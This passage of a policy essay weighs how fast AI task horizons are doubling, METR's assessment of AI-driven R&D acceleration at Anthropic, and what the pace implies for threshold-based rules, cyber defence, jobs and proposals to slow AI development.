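| 7 months | 3 hours 17 minutes |
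| 131 days | 6 hours 54 minutes |
| 4 months | 8 hours |
| 89 days | 17 hours |
| Measured, February 2026 | about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66 hours) |

Even the lower end of METR's interval is well above three hours and 17 minutes. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours in December 2025, whereas doubling every seven months would have given less than three. Officials who quoted seven months in 2026 therefore probably understated recent growth on the test, even where their wording made the finding sound broader than it was. The three faster rates in the table all give results inside the interval, so one year's growth is not enough to determine which is right.

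The old rate was much more accurate at 80% success. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to about an hour and ten minutes, while doubling every seven months would have brought it to 49 minutes. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noticed that Opus 4.6 lay almost exactly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart. But METR's fitted curve may have underestimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, since removing a few failures on easy tasks raised it to more than two hours. Without those failures, the 80% horizon also grew much faster than the old trend.

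### Reasons to expect slower growth

According to that forum post, horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before, and growth is likely to slow again in 2026 or 2027. The main reason given is that developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for this kind of training can increase the amount tenfold and still have 90% left for everything else. Another tenfold increase would take all of its computing power. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power.

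Total computing power has limits too. The same author expects that buying chips at an ever faster rate would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. Ord has suggested that growth also sped up temporarily because developers let models use much more computing power while working on a task. If he is right, growth should also return to its earlier rate.

Mythos Preview might also be a one-off. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it is a single data point and that its results may come from an unusually large, unsustainable increase in training compute.

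A slowdown would not undo the progress already made. In two years of doubling every three and a half months, the horizon doubles nearly seven times, compared with about three and a half times at the old rate, and ends up roughly ten times as long as it would have at that rate. A government that had planned around the old trend would be about two years behind, even if growth then returned to the old rate.

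There is little sign of a slowdown so far. The 3.6-month doubling time reported from METR's November update is almost the same as the forum author's January estimate. But the 3.6-month figure is unconfirmed, and a line fitted over several years would respond slowly to a recent change.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

The best evidence for faster growth is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

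Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's calculation came out higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included unreleased models.

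METR's estimate depends on how it does the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. Ord also arrived at 1.4, by treating Mythos Preview as a one-off jump from a much bigger training run. METR cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

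The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. METR attributed most of it to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the speed-up. The two findings are partly compatible, because companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

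According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. He may be right, but outsiders can't assess the redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster.

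METR's finding still changed the minds of some people who had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who had analysed METR's trend in 2025, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He now says he was seriously wrong. Anthropic had not reached recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

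Naam's rule of thumb for converting the speed-up into task horizons is that about five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If 50% horizons follow the same pattern, an index that rises 1.4 times as fast would shorten a four-month doubling time to just under three months, and one that rises twice as fast would shorten it to two. Going from 16 hours to 167 would then take about ten or seven months, respectively, instead of 14. The smaller speed-up is probably the better guide to METR's chart, because the chart follows the best models from all companies, and any gain Anthropic made by catching up would not have moved that frontier.

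The speed-up could also compound, because better models help build the next ones sooner. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

If doubling times keep shrinking, distant dates move much more than near ones. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, month-long tasks arrive after 12 months, instead of 14 at a constant four-month doubling time. Ten doublings, which would take the horizon from 16 hours to about eight working years, need 26 months instead of 40. A forecast of superintelligence therefore depends heavily on how quickly doubling times shrink, and METR has only about a year of faster growth to estimate this from. METR saw no major obstacle to further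 progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

### Early rules

The case for making rules early depends mainly on how long it takes to make them. If a law takes two years from first draft to enforcement, the task horizon grows elevenfold in that time if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four. In both cases the law would apply to AI systems very different from those legislators knew when they wrote it. Supporters of early rules therefore don't need an exact doubling time, as long as growth doesn't stop soon.

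Critics see the same speed as a reason against early laws, which may regulate the wrong things if nobody can foresee what AI will be like after task horizons grow 64-fold. One compromise is a rule that takes effect when a measurement crosses a threshold, so nobody has to predict the date.

Anthropic set such a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. It planned to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time progress reached twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided the speed-up was plausibly due to AI. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data.

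METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic told investors in early November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and 80,000 Hours reports that a later filing said it had.

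A threshold rule thus requires no forecast, but it depends entirely on the measurement. A company that measures its own progress has an incentive to stay just below the threshold, and outsiders may not learn until months later that it has crossed it. Legislators who wanted to write a similar rule into law would have to give an independent body access to the data, and probably the right to publish its findings.

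### Cyber defence

The case for basic cyber precautions depends very little on the trend, because the precautions also protect against ordinary criminals. The weakest premise in that case is that criminals will adopt the new tools quickly, but a firm that takes the precautions loses little if the premise is wrong.

The trend matters more for slow projects. If a hospital needs three years to replace its outdated equipment, task horizons would double about five times in that period at the seven-month rate and nine times at the four-month rate. The hospital would therefore need to start before AI-driven attacks become common.

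### Job losses and economic growth

A forecast that many people will lose their jobs by a certain date depends on all four premises. Witkin rejects the inference from test tasks to real work, and for most occupations nobody has the measurements that could prove him wrong.

Others accept that AI will become capable enough but think adoption determines how fast the economy changes. Rinehart argued this in the Senate, and the figures from the Council of Economic Advisers give the argument some support. The share of firms using AI to produce goods or services reached about 10% after doubling roughly every 18 months. At that rate it would reach 40% in three years, while a task horizon that doubled every four months would grow 512-fold over the same period.

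Adoption could speed up as AI improves, because a firm may have to reorganise less for an agent that can finish a week's work than for one that needs help every hour. Todd notes that the leading AI companies' revenue seems to be growing faster, which suggests customers are using more AI. But he attributes the faster growth to Anthropic and thinks it may slow now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI.

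Anthropic's experience also shows why output doesn't grow as fast as the length of the tasks AI can do. In informal polls, staff who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence and estimated that the company as a whole was about twice as fast. Both numbers could be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. If 55% of the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes about half the time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast.

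In the wider economy, AI cannot yet do much of the work that limits output, such as building a factory or getting permission to build it. People who expect explosive growth answer that the share of work left to humans will shrink. If it fell from 45% to 20%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 2.2 times to 5 times. The two sides disagree about how quickly that share will fall, and a more precise doubling time for software tasks would do little to settle this.

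### Slowing AI development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

The argument for slowing down requires that growth continue and that AI become dangerous before safety work catches up. The task-horizon trend is evidence about the timing but does not measure the danger. METR judged the two separately, agreeing with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low even though it thought progress had plausibly already doubled in speed.

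Supporters of a slowdown have a better argument, which is that safety testing takes time. If a company tests each new model for three months, the longest task horizon grows by about 70% during testing if it doubles every four months, and nearly triples if it doubles every two. By the time testers finished with one model, a much more capable one would be ready. This argument holds even if the horizons greatly overstate how much real work models can do, because it depends only on how fast the models improve.

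Opponents can accept all of this and still deny that a slowdown would help, for reasons that don't depend on the doubling time. Competitors who refused to slow down could overtake the companies that did, and the public would wait longer for any medical or scientific benefits.

### When a wrong doubling time matters

People who use rough figures often say that a wrong doubling time only changes when a prediction comes true. This is largely right if growth continues and test results eventually carry over to real work. Even Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon closes a large gap. But if growth levels off first, or agents never become reliable enough for a particular job, the prediction will not come true.

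Where the error only moves the date, its importance depends on how long a measure takes to prepare. Suppose a government wants a measure in place before agents can complete month-long tasks. On the 50% trend, that will happen 14 months after April 2026 if the doubling time is four months, or 24 months after if it is seven. At either rate, the government can wait for new measurements if preparation takes six months, but should start at once if it takes three years. The doubling time changes the decision only if preparation takes between 14 and 24 months. For example, an 18-month programme started in April 2026 would finish four months too late at the faster rate, but six months early at the slower one.

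Some policies do more harm than others when they are mistimed. Training inspectors ten months too early wastes some salaries. Halting the development of new models ten months too early delays everything useful those models would have done, and companies and governments might abandon the halt before the danger arrived. Halting ten months too late could defeat the purpose. Anyone who proposes a halt therefore has to defend a particular date, or a measurable event that would trigger it, and the doubling time alone provides neither.
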